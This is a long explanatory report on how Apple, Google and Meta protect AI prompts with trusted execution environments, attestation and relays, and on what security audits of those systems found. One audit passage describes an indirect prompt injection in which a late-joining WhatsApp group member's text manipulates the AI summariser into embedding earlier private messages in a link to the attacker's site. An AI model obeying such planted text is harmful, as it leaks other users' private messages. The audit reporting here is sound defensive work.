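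In the sketch, a small program called the loader is the only part of the inference server that handles readable text. It decrypts the prompt, passes it to the chip that runs the model and encrypts the answer. The loader runs only code that several Anthropic engineers have reviewed. A separate key server releases the decryption key after the loader's machine has proved by remote attestation that it is running the approved software.

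Anthropic was open about the gaps. The text is also readable on the API server, which receives each request, and the post does not cover that server's security. Not every AI chip supported confidential computing, so Anthropic would still have to trust its cloud providers to protect the buildings and the software that keeps customers' machines separate.

Besides protecting users' data, the design is meant to keep thieves from stealing Claude's weights, and a TEE can help with that even if no user ever checks it. The protection for users depends largely on who can check the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting the customer verify which software handles the data and where the data goes. Without this, they write, the customer "must explicitly trust the model owner". A TEE that only Anthropic can check would protect a customer from the cloud provider, but the customer would still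 have to trust Anthropic. Anthropic said it was exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and run their own key servers.

OpenAI is closer to a product. On 25 November 2026 Altman announced that a small group of business customers had begun testing Private Inference, which processes prompts in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI has not set a date for general release and is still adding the necessary computing capacity. The employee in charge called the test a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone", but it does not yet cover consumer ChatGPT.

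凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, groups Private Inference with Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and concludes that both companies are moving from promising not to look at data to being unable to see it. This overstates what Anthropic's system does. It changes who stores the text and who holds the key, but Anthropic's servers still have to read each prompt to answer it. OpenAI is aiming to make itself unable to see the data, but customers will be able to confirm that only if they can find out what the software inside the TEE does. Servan-Schreiber argues that OpenAI would have to publish its inference code to make this possible. Tinfoil publishes its own code and so benefits from this argument, but the reasoning still holds, because proof that a certain program is running is of little use to customers who don't know what it does.

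Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, trusted execution environments and attestation give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy promises do. Tetali also lists unsolved problems with such systems, including how to handle software updates and users' appeals against decisions.

### Zoom and the cost of a false label

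If a company's label turns out to be false, customers may have a legal remedy. The clearest precedent is Zoom, which had advertised "end-to-end" encryption for years when The Intercept reported in March 2020 that its video meetings did not have it. Zoom said it had meant encryption between one "Zoom end point" and another. The same ambiguity about what counts as an "end" makes the phrase unreliable for chatbots.

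The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with Zoom in November 2020. It alleged that Zoom had misled users since at least 2016. Zoom held the keys to customers' meetings and could have used them to access the content. It had also advertised 256-bit encryption while using a weaker version, and had left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, although it had promised to encrypt them as soon as the meeting ended. The keys were the most serious problem because they would let Zoom decrypt meetings without a brute-force search, which is infeasible even for 128-bit encryption.

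Under its settlement with the FTC, Zoom had to set up a security programme, stop misrepresenting its protections and submit to outside assessments every two years for 20 years. It paid no fine because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deception of this kind, though the FTC can seek penalties if Zoom breaks the order. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it gave nothing to the users Zoom had misled. In 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a private lawsuit over this and other privacy complaints, without admitting wrongdoing.

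The FTC could act against Zoom because "end-to-end encryption" has an accepted meaning that Zoom's meetings did not fit. "OpenAI does not retain prompts" is also specific enough to be false, but "private" alone is probably too vague. Investigators can also demand internal records that customers will never see. But according to the FTC, Zoom had been making the false claim for about four years, and a settlement cannot make exposed conversations secret again.

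In October 2020, Zoom changed its product to match the label and began offering meetings in which the participants' devices create and hold the encryption keys. It could do this because its servers only have to pass the video along.

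## Remote attestation: proving which software is running

AI companies cannot copy Zoom's solution, because their servers have to read a prompt to answer it. Apple, Google and Meta therefore run some of their AI services inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), and use remote attestation to tell a user's phone which software is running there before the phone sends anything. The phone can then check part of the company's promise instead of relying on trust. How much it can check depends on what the company discloses about the software and on who could tamper with the machine.

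### What a TEE protects

A server's administrator can normally read the memory of any program running on it. A TEE prevents this in hardware. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, revised 20 October 2026) explains how this works in the AMD processors behind some of WhatsApp's AI features. The software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a separate computer simulated inside the server. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that it never reveals to the rest of the server, so an administrator who copied the memory would get scrambled data. The processor also stops the rest of the server from altering or rearranging the memory.

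Language models need specialised chips, which in Meta's case come from NVIDIA, so the protection has to cover those too. The confidential virtual machine checks the NVIDIA chip's identity and software, then opens an encrypted channel to it. The text is readable only inside this protected area, where the model processes it.

A TEE protects a program from outside access but does not restrict what the program does, so the user needs to know which program is inside. The measurement, a fingerprint computed from the software, identifies it. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a program of any size, and changing a single character of the program produces a completely different fingerprint. Finding another program with the same fingerprint by trial and error would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

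### One request, step by step

Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of unread messages. Meta's service, Private Processing, handles the request as follows:

1. Before using a new version of its server software, Meta computes the fingerprint and submits it to a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare records the time and signs the entry.
2. When a server starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip measures the first layer of software. Each layer then checks the next before starting it, up to the program that will handle requests.
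3. The user's phone contacts the server through a relay and sends a random number.
4. The TEE creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one. The AMD chip signs a report that contains the measurement and ties it to the public key and the phone's random number.
5. The phone checks the report. AMD must have vouched for the chip, the random number and public key must match, and Cloudflare must have signed the fingerprints of the software. None of the software may be out of date or on Meta's list of withdrawn versions.
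6. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages. If they all succeed, the phone and the TEE agree on a temporary key, and the phone sends the messages encrypted with it.
7. The software in the TEE decrypts the messages, runs the model and returns an encrypted summary. It stores nothing, so if the user asks a follow-up question, the phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

Each item in the report blocks a different attack. Every AMD chip has its own secret, set at the factory, and signs with a key derived from it, so Meta cannot produce a valid report just by writing software that imitates a chip. The random number shows that the report is new. Without it, a server could replay a report from a time when it was running the expected software. The public key prevents a machine in the middle from passing on a genuine report and then receiving the messages itself.

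In Apple's slightly different version, an iPhone encrypts a request with the public keys of servers it has already checked, so only those servers can decrypt it.

Attestation proves only what the measurement covers. If a server reads a settings file that nobody measured, someone could edit that file to change the program's behaviour without changing the fingerprint. Trail of Bits, which audited Meta's system before its launch, warns in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that every unmeasured input of this kind can become a vulnerability.

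### Why the log has to be public

With attestation alone, a company could run one program for most users and another for a journalist it wanted to watch, and both could produce valid reports. A public log makes this much harder, because phones refuse any program missing from it and anyone can see an unexpected entry.

This works only if the keeper of the log can't secretly rewrite it. A common solution is a Merkle tree. The log computes a fingerprint for each pair of entries, then for each pair of those fingerprints, and so on until only one remains. Changing an old entry changes this final fingerprint, so anyone who saved the earlier one will notice. In a log of a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular entry is there.

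In *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced its service in 2024, Apple promises a log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that its log is "a simple log maintained by a third party" and is not based on a Merkle tree. Outsiders can fetch the entries from Cloudflare, the third party, but they have to trust it more not to tamper with the record than they would with a Merkle tree.

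### The relay that hides the user's address

An attacker who has broken into one server will want to direct a particular person's requests to it. To prevent this, all three companies hide who sent each request. Apple and Meta use a method called Oblivious HTTP. The phone encrypts its request and sends it to a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the request. It removes the address and forwards the request to the AI company, whose systems choose a server without being able to identify the sender.

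The phone still has to prove it is entitled to use the service. Apple uses blind signatures, which work like signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Apple signs a single-use token without seeing its contents, so it can later recognise the token as valid but cannot tell which user received it. Meta and Google use anonymous credentials for the same purpose.

Meta's phones also get the encryption keys for this connection from Fastly, another infrastructure company. If Meta handed out the keys itself, it could give one person a unique key and use it to recognise that person's requests.

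The relay makes targeted spying harder, but it cannot protect everyone from a compromised server. Suppose an attacker controls one server out of 10,000, and each request goes to a server chosen at random. Someone who makes 1,000 requests a year has a 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>1,000</sup> chance, or about 10%, of sending at least one to the attacker's server. The attacker can't choose the victims, but there would be many of them if the service had millions of users.

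The design has two other limits. The relay and the AI company could identify a user by combining what they know. The relay also hides the user's address but not a name the user types into the prompt.

### Why attestation needs disclosure

Attestation shows which program is running, but someone has to inspect that program to learn what it does. A program could answer each prompt and then send a copy to the company's advertising department. The service would not be private, but it would still pass every check. The TEE would run the program as written, the chip would sign a correct measurement, and the phone would find the fingerprint in the log.

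The value of attestation therefore depends on how much of the program outsiders can examine:

| What the company publishes | What outsiders can establish | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints only | When the software changes, and whether everyone gets the same versions | What any version does |
| Program files | What the program does, after slow expert analysis | Whether they have missed something in a large file of machine instructions |
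| Source code | What the programmers wrote, in a form that is much easier to read | Whether the running program came from that code |
| Source code with a reproducible build | That the running program came from the code they read | Whether the code has flaws that nobody noticed |

The last two rows differ because a program called a compiler translates source code into machine instructions before the computer runs them. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler includes the time of day, and even a tiny difference changes the whole fingerprint. In a reproducible build, the developers remove such differences, so anyone can compile the published code and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation. Without a reproducible build, a company could publish clean source code and run a program with something added.

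Full disclosure lets reviewers look for flaws, but they can still miss them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on NEAR AI, a small company that runs models in TEEs with attestation and open-source software. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker exploited flaws in that software and ran malicious code. The hardware worked as intended, but the genuine, attested program was vulnerable. Another company, teemoon, had been reviewing each new version since July. In August it reported that some administrative controls lacked a password, but it missed the flaws that made this dangerous.

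A second provider in Miller's account, Phala, suffered a breach on a server running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Attestation could not help there because the system was not using the advertised protection.

### What Apple publishes

Apple discloses the most of the three. It records the fingerprints of all code that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers in a log, and iPhones will send data only to servers running logged software. It also promised to publish the program files for every version within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update replaces that version first. These files include the low-level software that starts the machine, which Apple normally encrypts.

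A phone enforces the first promise but not the second. A version can handle prompts for up to 90 days before outsiders see its program file, so inspection may come too late to protect the people who used it. But the fingerprint is already on record, so Apple could not later substitute a harmless file, and a missing file would attract attention.

Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts, so nobody outside the company can compile the whole system and compare fingerprints. Its Virtual Research Environment makes the program files easier to study by letting researchers run a nearly identical copy of the server software on a Mac. Apple also pays for reports of serious flaws.

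Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Drinor, a researcher at the security company, used the research environment to find a flaw that undermined the service's privacy guarantees, and received $150,000 for it. The flaw was in Apple's own published software, so attestation would have confirmed the flawed program as genuine, and someone had to read the program to find the flaw.

Apple's servers originally used only Apple-designed chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company extended the service to Google's data centres in 2026 because it wanted NVIDIA chips for its most demanding models. These machines also contain Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved.

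Because Apple no longer designs or houses these machines, it added two precautions. A public ledger lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service, to make it harder to slip in a doctored machine. Where a compromised component could leak user data, chips from at least two independent manufacturers must support the attestation, so an attacker who stole only one manufacturer's signing keys could not fake a server.

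Apple promised to publish all program files for the Google machines as well, and to give researchers in its bounty programme access to live servers in a research mode. It planned to phase in the protections during a preview over the summer of 2026, and to release an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

### What Google publishes

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 with much less disclosure. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Google's Gemini models on the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google published the fingerprints of its server programs in a public ledger but left inspection of the programs themselves to future releases. It did open-source the library that encrypts the connection between phone and server.

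The phone's check was also weaker than in the other two designs. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, they explain that the phone did not verify the hardware's signed report itself. It encrypted its data to a fixed public key, and a Google system called Keystore held the matching private key. Keystore would use that key for a server only after another Google system, Borg Prime, had checked the server's attestation. The phone therefore relied on Google to check which software the server was running.

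Google acknowledged the difficulty. Its plans for later versions included letting experts inspect the attestation evidence, which would reduce the threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system".

In September 2026, Google released an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an outside audit, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026). Phones will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. Google also invited privacy researchers to review the design.

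The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), mainly concerned a plan to let an assistant remember earlier conversations across a user's devices. Until then the service had erased everything at the end of a task. Under the plan, Google will store the memory encrypted, with keys held only on the user's devices, and a TEE will decrypt it briefly when the model needs it.

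A thief who copied the stored memory would therefore get nothing readable. But the plan makes the TEE a more valuable target, because someone who broke into it at the right moment might get months of personal details instead of a single request.

### What Meta publishes

Meta's disclosures fall between the other two. In its first announcement, in 2025, Meta promised to make program files available to researchers and to publish the source code of certain components, including the code that verifies attestations. The October 2026 white paper offers the program files to "eligible researchers", a narrower audience than Apple's, who can run them in conditions close to those of the real service. If a file contains another company's security fix that is still confidential, researchers may have to wait for it, typically for up to 90 days.

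Meta logs the fingerprints of its language models and system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) but keeps their contents private. It stresses that it withholds no executable code. This distinction is reasonable because the code determines where text can go, while a model or its instructions mostly affect what the answer says.

The distinction is less clear for web searches, which Private Processing can now perform. A search query has to leave the TEE, and a model helps determine what it contains. Meta has added safeguards for these queries, but researchers who can't examine the model or its instructions can only partly predict what a query might include.

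The service now goes beyond summaries and writing suggestions. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets WhatsApp users talk to its chatbot inside a TEE. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* calls this the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, an otherwise favourable commentary, describes the service's verifiable transparency as "still partial".

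| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fingerprints** | Public log of all code | Public ledger since 2025, extended in 2026 | Log kept by Cloudflare |
| **Program files** | Anyone, within 90 days | Wider inspection announced as a plan in 2025 | Eligible researchers |
| **Source code** | Some security-critical parts | The library for encrypted connections | Promised for some components |
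| **Help for researchers** | Simulated server, rewards | Rewards announced as a plan in 2025 | Near-production test conditions, rewards |

All three companies also pay for audits. Apple's quarterly audit reports cover how it installs and checks its servers. Apple points out that the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves.

### Who must still be trusted

For NCC Group, Anderson and colleagues judged that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing user data, unless the company "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. A single rogue administrator would fail to expose it, because separate teams and procedures protect Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware. But the company could make Borg Prime approve a modified server that sent copies of prompts elsewhere. Only the relay would then protect users, by making it hard to pick out one person.

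The reviewers considered this power unavoidable because some physical machine has to process the readable text, and whoever designs that machine could build in a hidden way to extract it. In theory, two techniques could avoid this. According to *AI Assistants*, homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data) would keep the text as confidential as end-to-end encryption does. With multi-party computation, several companies would each process a disguised share of the data, and a large group of them would have to conspire to reconstruct it.

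Both methods work for small tasks such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, so the reviewers expected practical AI services to depend on readable text for the foreseeable future.

Their argument proves only that users must trust a hardware manufacturer, not that the manufacturer must be the AI company. Google designed the TPUs, wrote the server software and operated the systems that checked it, so Google alone could defeat every safeguard except the relay. In Meta's design, AMD and NVIDIA make the chips, Cloudflare keeps the log and another company runs the relay. Meta controls the buildings and writes the software, but it would need help from one of these companies or a flaw in their products to read messages without leaving a trace in the log.

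Users also have to trust the app that performs the checks. Meta writes WhatsApp, including the code that uses AMD and Cloudflare keys stored in the app to recognise a valid report. A dishonest update could skip the checks or send the messages somewhere else. This weakness is smaller than it seems, because the app runs on millions of phones that researchers can examine, while they can't enter a data centre to examine a server.

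### Attacks by someone with access to the machine

TEE manufacturers do not promise protection against every attack. AMD excludes some side-channel attacks, which use one program to uncover another's secrets from the second program's effects on shared parts of the chip. Meta acknowledges that the NVIDIA chips it uses do not encrypt the memory built into the chip's package or the links that carry data between chips when a model needs several of them. Meta considers both hard to tap because of their high speeds and packaging, and it is evaluating newer chips that encrypt the links.

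In 2025 academic researchers published physical attacks that defeated TEEs based on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA technology. The attacks required physical access to a machine, but the equipment cost less than $1,000. Such an attack can expose the data on one server. If it also yields the secret that signs attestations, the attacker can make an unprotected computer pass for a genuine TEE, and a phone cannot detect the difference.

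The main concern for most users is that the AI company or its cloud provider already has the access that the attack requires, since a burglary at a data centre is unlikely. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, raised this concern about WhatsApp, arguing that a TEE's guarantees do not hold reliably against a well-funded attacker who can reach the hardware, and that this attacker could be an insider at Meta.

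Meta conceded in 2025 that researchers had repeatedly bypassed TEE protections and that physical attacks might make a compromised server look legitimate. Its defences include the relay, guarded buildings and server monitoring.

Apple went further in its original design, whose threat model includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the machine again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer watches. Only a small group of servers can read each request, so capturing one machine exposes few requests. These measures make an attack by an individual employee much harder. They are weaker evidence against an attack that Apple itself decides to carry out, since Apple runs the inspections and hires the observer.

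### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, doubts that TEEs belong in private messaging at all. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from end-to-end encryption's mathematical guarantee that the company running a messaging service can't access the messages. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the user's phone, but when a company's server does the work, they see a conflict with secure messaging that TEEs have not resolved.

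Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* reports a 2025 analysis that found that trusted execution environments (TEEs) fall short of the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption.

The critics are right on the technical point, and the companies largely agree. Apple wrote in 2024 that complete end-to-end encryption was not an option for its service. In its white paper, Meta aims for "the same level of privacy" but accepts that its system rests on different technology with different guarantees. It presents Private Processing as a way to raise the standard where end-to-end encryption is impossible and a phone is not powerful enough.

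The companies' best reply is that the realistic alternative is an ordinary AI server, where an employee or an intruder could copy prompts without anyone outside noticing, and a routine software update could start recording them by mistake. With attestation and a public log, a company that wanted to read prompts by changing its software would have to record the new version in the log, or phones would refuse to connect. Anyone who inspected that version could then discover the change. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* makes a similar case, calling TEEs the most credible way to combine the most capable models with reasonable protection for data.

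This reply is convincing for someone who would otherwise paste the same text into an ordinary chatbot. It is stronger for Apple than for Google's 2025 design, in which Borg Prime could have approved a modified server without the phone detecting it. It does not address the ACLU's objection, because a physical attack leaves no entry in a log.

The reply is weakest for group conversations. A WhatsApp user who asks for a summary also sends other people's messages to Meta's servers, and those people may have chosen WhatsApp because they did not want to trust a server. Meta makes the AI features optional, and the Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets users keep a chat's messages out of them. Portnoy and Klosowski acknowledge that encryption has never controlled what recipients do with a message. But a built-in summary button makes sharing a routine part of reading, whereas a friend who copies out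 a message knows they are sharing it.

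## What reviewers found when they examined private AI services

Attestation protects users only if the company has built the system correctly. Four published examinations tested whether Apple, Google and Meta had done so. Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to review WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch. Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute. Researchers in Germany studied Apple's Private Cloud Compute without a contract from Apple.

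All four groups found faults. The most serious were in Meta's system, where several could have led phones to trust a compromised server. Meta fixed most of these before launch.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Trail of Bits assigned six consultants to review WhatsApp's Private Processing from 3 to 28 February 2025. Of their 12 engineer-weeks, they spent two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code that summarises messages. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, say they had full access to the source code, the documentation and working servers. Their threat model included Meta employees who could reach the machines and attack them persistently. They ran Meta's confidential virtual machines under host software they had modified, to imitate such an insider.

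NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing Meta's private AI service in the first half of 2025. Its specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI mostly read source code, and ran some tests on development machines. They judged the service against seven assurances that Meta had specified, including that Meta cannot access the messages, that the service keeps nothing after it has answered, and that outside researchers can verify Meta's promises (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, 2025).

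| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 28 | 21 |
| High severity | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 14 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| Fully fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed, or accepted as a risk | 8 | 5 |

Both firms thought the basic design worked. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or that it kept them afterwards. Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that the service stored no user data.

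Both reports are dated 26 August 2025. They were published as Meta released an AI writing aid for WhatsApp, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. In April 2026 Trail of Bits published its own account, which said Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. In the detailed results, however, Hess and colleagues recorded two of the eight high-severity faults as only partly resolved. The eight findings that Meta did not fix were all of low severity or informational, and Meta gave a reason for each.

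### The high-severity faults in Meta's system

Two of the eight faults involved data that the measurement did not cover. A server loaded a file of settings after the processor had fingerprinted its software. Some settings can make a program load additional code, so a malicious employee could have run spying software inside the TEE while phones still received the approved fingerprint. Meta could not easily add the settings to the measurement because they describe parts of its internal network that can change quickly. Instead, the server now accepts only settings whose names are on a fixed list, as Bakos Lang and colleagues confirmed. It also limits their length and rejects any character that could have a special meaning in a command.

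The other unmeasured data were the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The host machine supplies these tables and could have used them to present a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta wrote a new start-up program that verifies the tables. Tampering with them now changes the measurement, so the phone can detect it.

A third fault was in how WhatsApp checked for security updates. AMD regularly repairs the software on its security processor, and researchers have published attacks on old versions, so a phone needs to check how recent a server's version is (its patch level). WhatsApp took the patch level from the attestation report, but a compromised old version could have reported a newer one. AMD also signs a certificate for each chip that includes the patch level, and compromised software cannot forge this certificate. WhatsApp now checks the report against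 the certificate and refuses servers below a minimum patch level.

An attacker could also reuse attestation reports, because the version that Trail of Bits examined did not include a random number from the phone in each one. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by adding the number.

Another fault was that a valid report showed that a genuine AMD chip had signed it, but not that the chip belonged to Meta. AMD sells millions of these chips, and academics have extracted the signing key from at least one at low cost. AMD also keeps a copy of the secret from which each chip's keys derive, so an attacker could try to steal a secret from AMD. Guards at Meta's data centres would not prevent either theft. But the attacker would still have to compromise part of Meta's network, because phones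 add a second layer of encryption that only Meta's gateway can remove. When NCC Group checked the repairs in April 2025, Meta was still planning to publish a list of its own chips. Meta later said it had begun publishing the identities of authorised machines in an external log.

The last three high-severity faults were these:

- The servers did not verify the attestation of the NVIDIA chips that run the model.
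- The log did not properly separate different types of software, which could have kept researchers from finding every program that handled messages.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the server software from source code.

Meta fully fixed the log and partly fixed two of three other faults: the NVIDIA check was missing, the software could not be rebuilt, and nothing showed who owned the AMD chip.

### How far the two audits agreed

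The two firms examined the same system at about the same time, so comparing their reports also helps show how reliable such audits are. They agreed on some important points. Both found that Meta itself handed out the keys for the connection that hides users' identities, a job Fastly now does. Both also found that an old version of the server software could remain acceptable indefinitely, even if it had a known vulnerability. Meta fixed both problems.

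The firms often disagreed about how serious a fault was:

| Fault | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Patch level taken on trust | High | Low |
| Settings left out of the measurement | High | Low |
| Approved software never expires | Informational | Medium |

Part of the difference comes from NCC Group's method, which combines the damage an attack could do with the difficulty of carrying it out. It therefore gave the patch-level fault a high impact but a low overall risk. For the settings file, however, the firms seem to have seen different dangers. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that somebody could change network addresses without detection, while Trail of Bits realised that the settings could also bring in malicious code. A buyer who compares products by their number of high-severity findings may therefore be seeing differences between the auditors rather than the products.

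Each firm also found problems that the other did not list. NCC Group's report has no finding about the hardware tables. By considering how people use group chats, NCC Group found a fault in the summaries themselves that Trail of Bits did not list. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group late cannot see its earlier messages, but could have posted text that manipulated the AI into putting some of them into a web link in another member's summary. If that member had tapped the link, the messages would have gone to the attacker's website. Meta fixed this by making links in summaries impossible to tap.

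The two firms spent about 175 working days on the system between them, but there is no reason to think they found everything. Bakos Lang and colleagues acknowledge that no such review could be exhaustive.

### The audit of Google's Private AI Compute

NCC Group's review for Google took ten consultants 100 person-days, including 15 spent preparing a public report. The technical work ran from April to September 2025. Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings: three medium-risk, four low-risk and four informational.

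Two of the medium-risk findings could have let an attacker overload a program with messages, which would interrupt the service without revealing anyone's data. The third affects privacy. Google hides users' internet addresses, but it can still see when a device signs in and when a request arrives. If only one person were using the service at that moment, Google could match the two. It might also recognise someone who regularly sends unusually large documents. Anderson and colleagues considered timing the most prominent privacy risk, partly because an insider acting alone might exploit it without being noticed, though they thought doing so would be difficult in practice. Google replied that the service has so many users at once that matching them to requests is hard.

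Google's shorter list does not mean that its system was safer than Meta's, because the two audits differed in scope. At least five of the eight high-severity faults that Trail of Bits found in Meta's system arose from the way it used AMD's technology. NCC Group's agreement with Google excluded the AMD-based platform for confidential computing, as well as the phone apps, so its audit could not show whether Google had avoided similar faults.

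The consultants also had to rely on Google for some of their evidence. When a program crashes, the computer often saves a copy of the program's memory to help engineers find the cause. For a private AI service, that copy could contain users' prompts. Google said it had switched this feature off, but the consultants lacked permission to check. Google shared a screen with them and deliberately crashed three programs, and no copies appeared. This was better evidence than Google's word alone, but it still relied on Google's tools to report what happened on its servers.

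Anderson and colleagues noticed that engineers could still read the three programs' error messages, which might include private text. Google answered that its software automatically removes user data from these messages. The reviewers had to accept this, along with Google's statement that only those three programs handle users' raw data.

The consultants also quickly checked more than 370 internal services that the system was allowed to contact, looking for any that might threaten privacy. Some links to the services' descriptions were broken, and the consultants sometimes had to guess which description was the right one.

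Trail of Bits and NCC Group both returned to check Meta's fixes. The public report on Google marks all 11 findings only as "Reported". Google said it was working on them, but the report doesn't show which fixes succeeded.

### The independent study of Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues examined the service from the user's side. They analysed Apple's software on a Mac, confirmed the results on an iPhone meant for security research, and sent their own requests to the live service. The researchers, based mainly at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam and the Technical University of Darmstadt, had German public funding. They presented the work on 30 June 2026 at WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security.

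In their talk, Dittmar and colleagues reported more than 40,000 requests over about 20 hours of continuous testing. The requests were mostly exam-style questions to check the model's accuracy, so their number is a poor measure of how thoroughly the team tested Apple's security. The privacy findings came from studying the software and from a few experiments with the tokens that give a device access.

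The reviewers' main finding was that Apple's devices do use the published protocol. The differences are in the tokens, which come in two kinds. A device first obtains a long-lived token, which shows that it is entitled to use the service. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens and uses one for each request. Apple signs both kinds without being able to connect them to a user's account.

In the internet standard that Apple's system resembles, every token contains a random number. Apple's one-time tokens instead contain a number computed from the long-lived token T and an extra value *s*, called a salt:

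number = SHA-256(T, *s*)

Anyone who has the long-lived token, the salt and the one-time token can repeat the computation, confirm that the two tokens belong together, and so tell which requests came from the same device. The device's owner would still be anonymous unless the text of a request revealed their name. Apple limits the risk by sending all three values only to the server that processes the request, so an attacker would have to break into the servers that handled the requests to link them.

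According to Apple's source code, this arrangement lets the server check that a one-time token came from a particular long-lived token. Apple stated in its documentation that the server made this check. But when the researchers combined tokens from two different Macs, the service accepted them. Apple had therefore made requests easier to link for a check that its servers did not perform.

The experiments revealed three other weaknesses. One-time tokens worked between two and five times before the service rejected them. A single device could obtain six long-lived tokens in a row before reaching a limit. The servers also accepted long-lived tokens without a valid signature, although the published source code includes a signature check. These weaknesses mainly make it harder for Apple to stop people from overusing the service. They do not expose anyone's messages, and an attacker would still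 need a valid one-time token to make a request.

The missing signature check is the most useful of these results for judging other private AI services because it shows the limits of published source code. Someone who had only read Apple's code would have concluded that the servers verify signatures, and it took an experiment on the live service to show that they don't. The researchers think the check exists but is not activated. A setting could turn it off, so Apple would not need to run secret software.

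Dittmar and colleagues also found that the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if Apple deletes them. This is weak evidence of deletion, because a server that secretly stored all requests but never used them in later answers would have passed the same test.

The device either handles a task itself or sends it to Apple, without notifying the user. In the versions tested, proofreading stayed on the device, but summarising a text sent it to Private Cloud Compute. Users who wanted to avoid the server had no setting to keep everything local.

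The researchers told Apple about the weaknesses before submitting their paper. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. The risk to most users is small, and clarifying the documentation is a reasonable way to correct an inaccurate description, but it does not remove the link between the tokens.

### Scope, source code and publication

These examinations differed in more than who paid for them:

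| | Audits for Meta and Google | Study of Apple |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Agreed with the company | Chosen by the researchers, within what they could reach |
| **Source code** | Private code, shown to the auditors | Only the parts that Apple publishes |
| **Publication** | Full reports for Meta, a summary for Google | Full paper and testing tools |
| **Version examined** | Meta's before launch, Google's in development during 2025 | Live service, mostly from December 2025 to March 2026 |
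| **Check on repairs** | Yes for Meta, none published for Google | Apple changed only its documentation |

A company that agrees the scope with its auditor can keep a weak part of the system out of the review, though it can also have good reasons for a narrow scope, such as an unfinished component. An honest report lists the exclusions, as NCC Group's did for Google, but a company that advertises "an independent audit" may not mention them. Dittmar and colleagues could ask any question they liked, including whether Apple's accuracy figures were right, but they had no access to Apple's servers and had to infer what happened there from the responses.

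Payment does not seem to have made the auditors lenient towards Meta. Trail of Bits reported eight serious faults in Meta's product, and both it and NCC Group publicly urged Meta to publish source code and work towards reproducible builds. The bigger problem is selection, because if a company dislikes the result of an audit it commissioned, outsiders may never learn that the audit took place. Every page of NCC Group's report on Meta still carries the words "Client Confidential", and for Google the firm wrote detailed private reports before it prepared the public one. Academic researchers do not need the company's permission to publish, and Midnight Blue did not need permission to publish its findings on TETRA.

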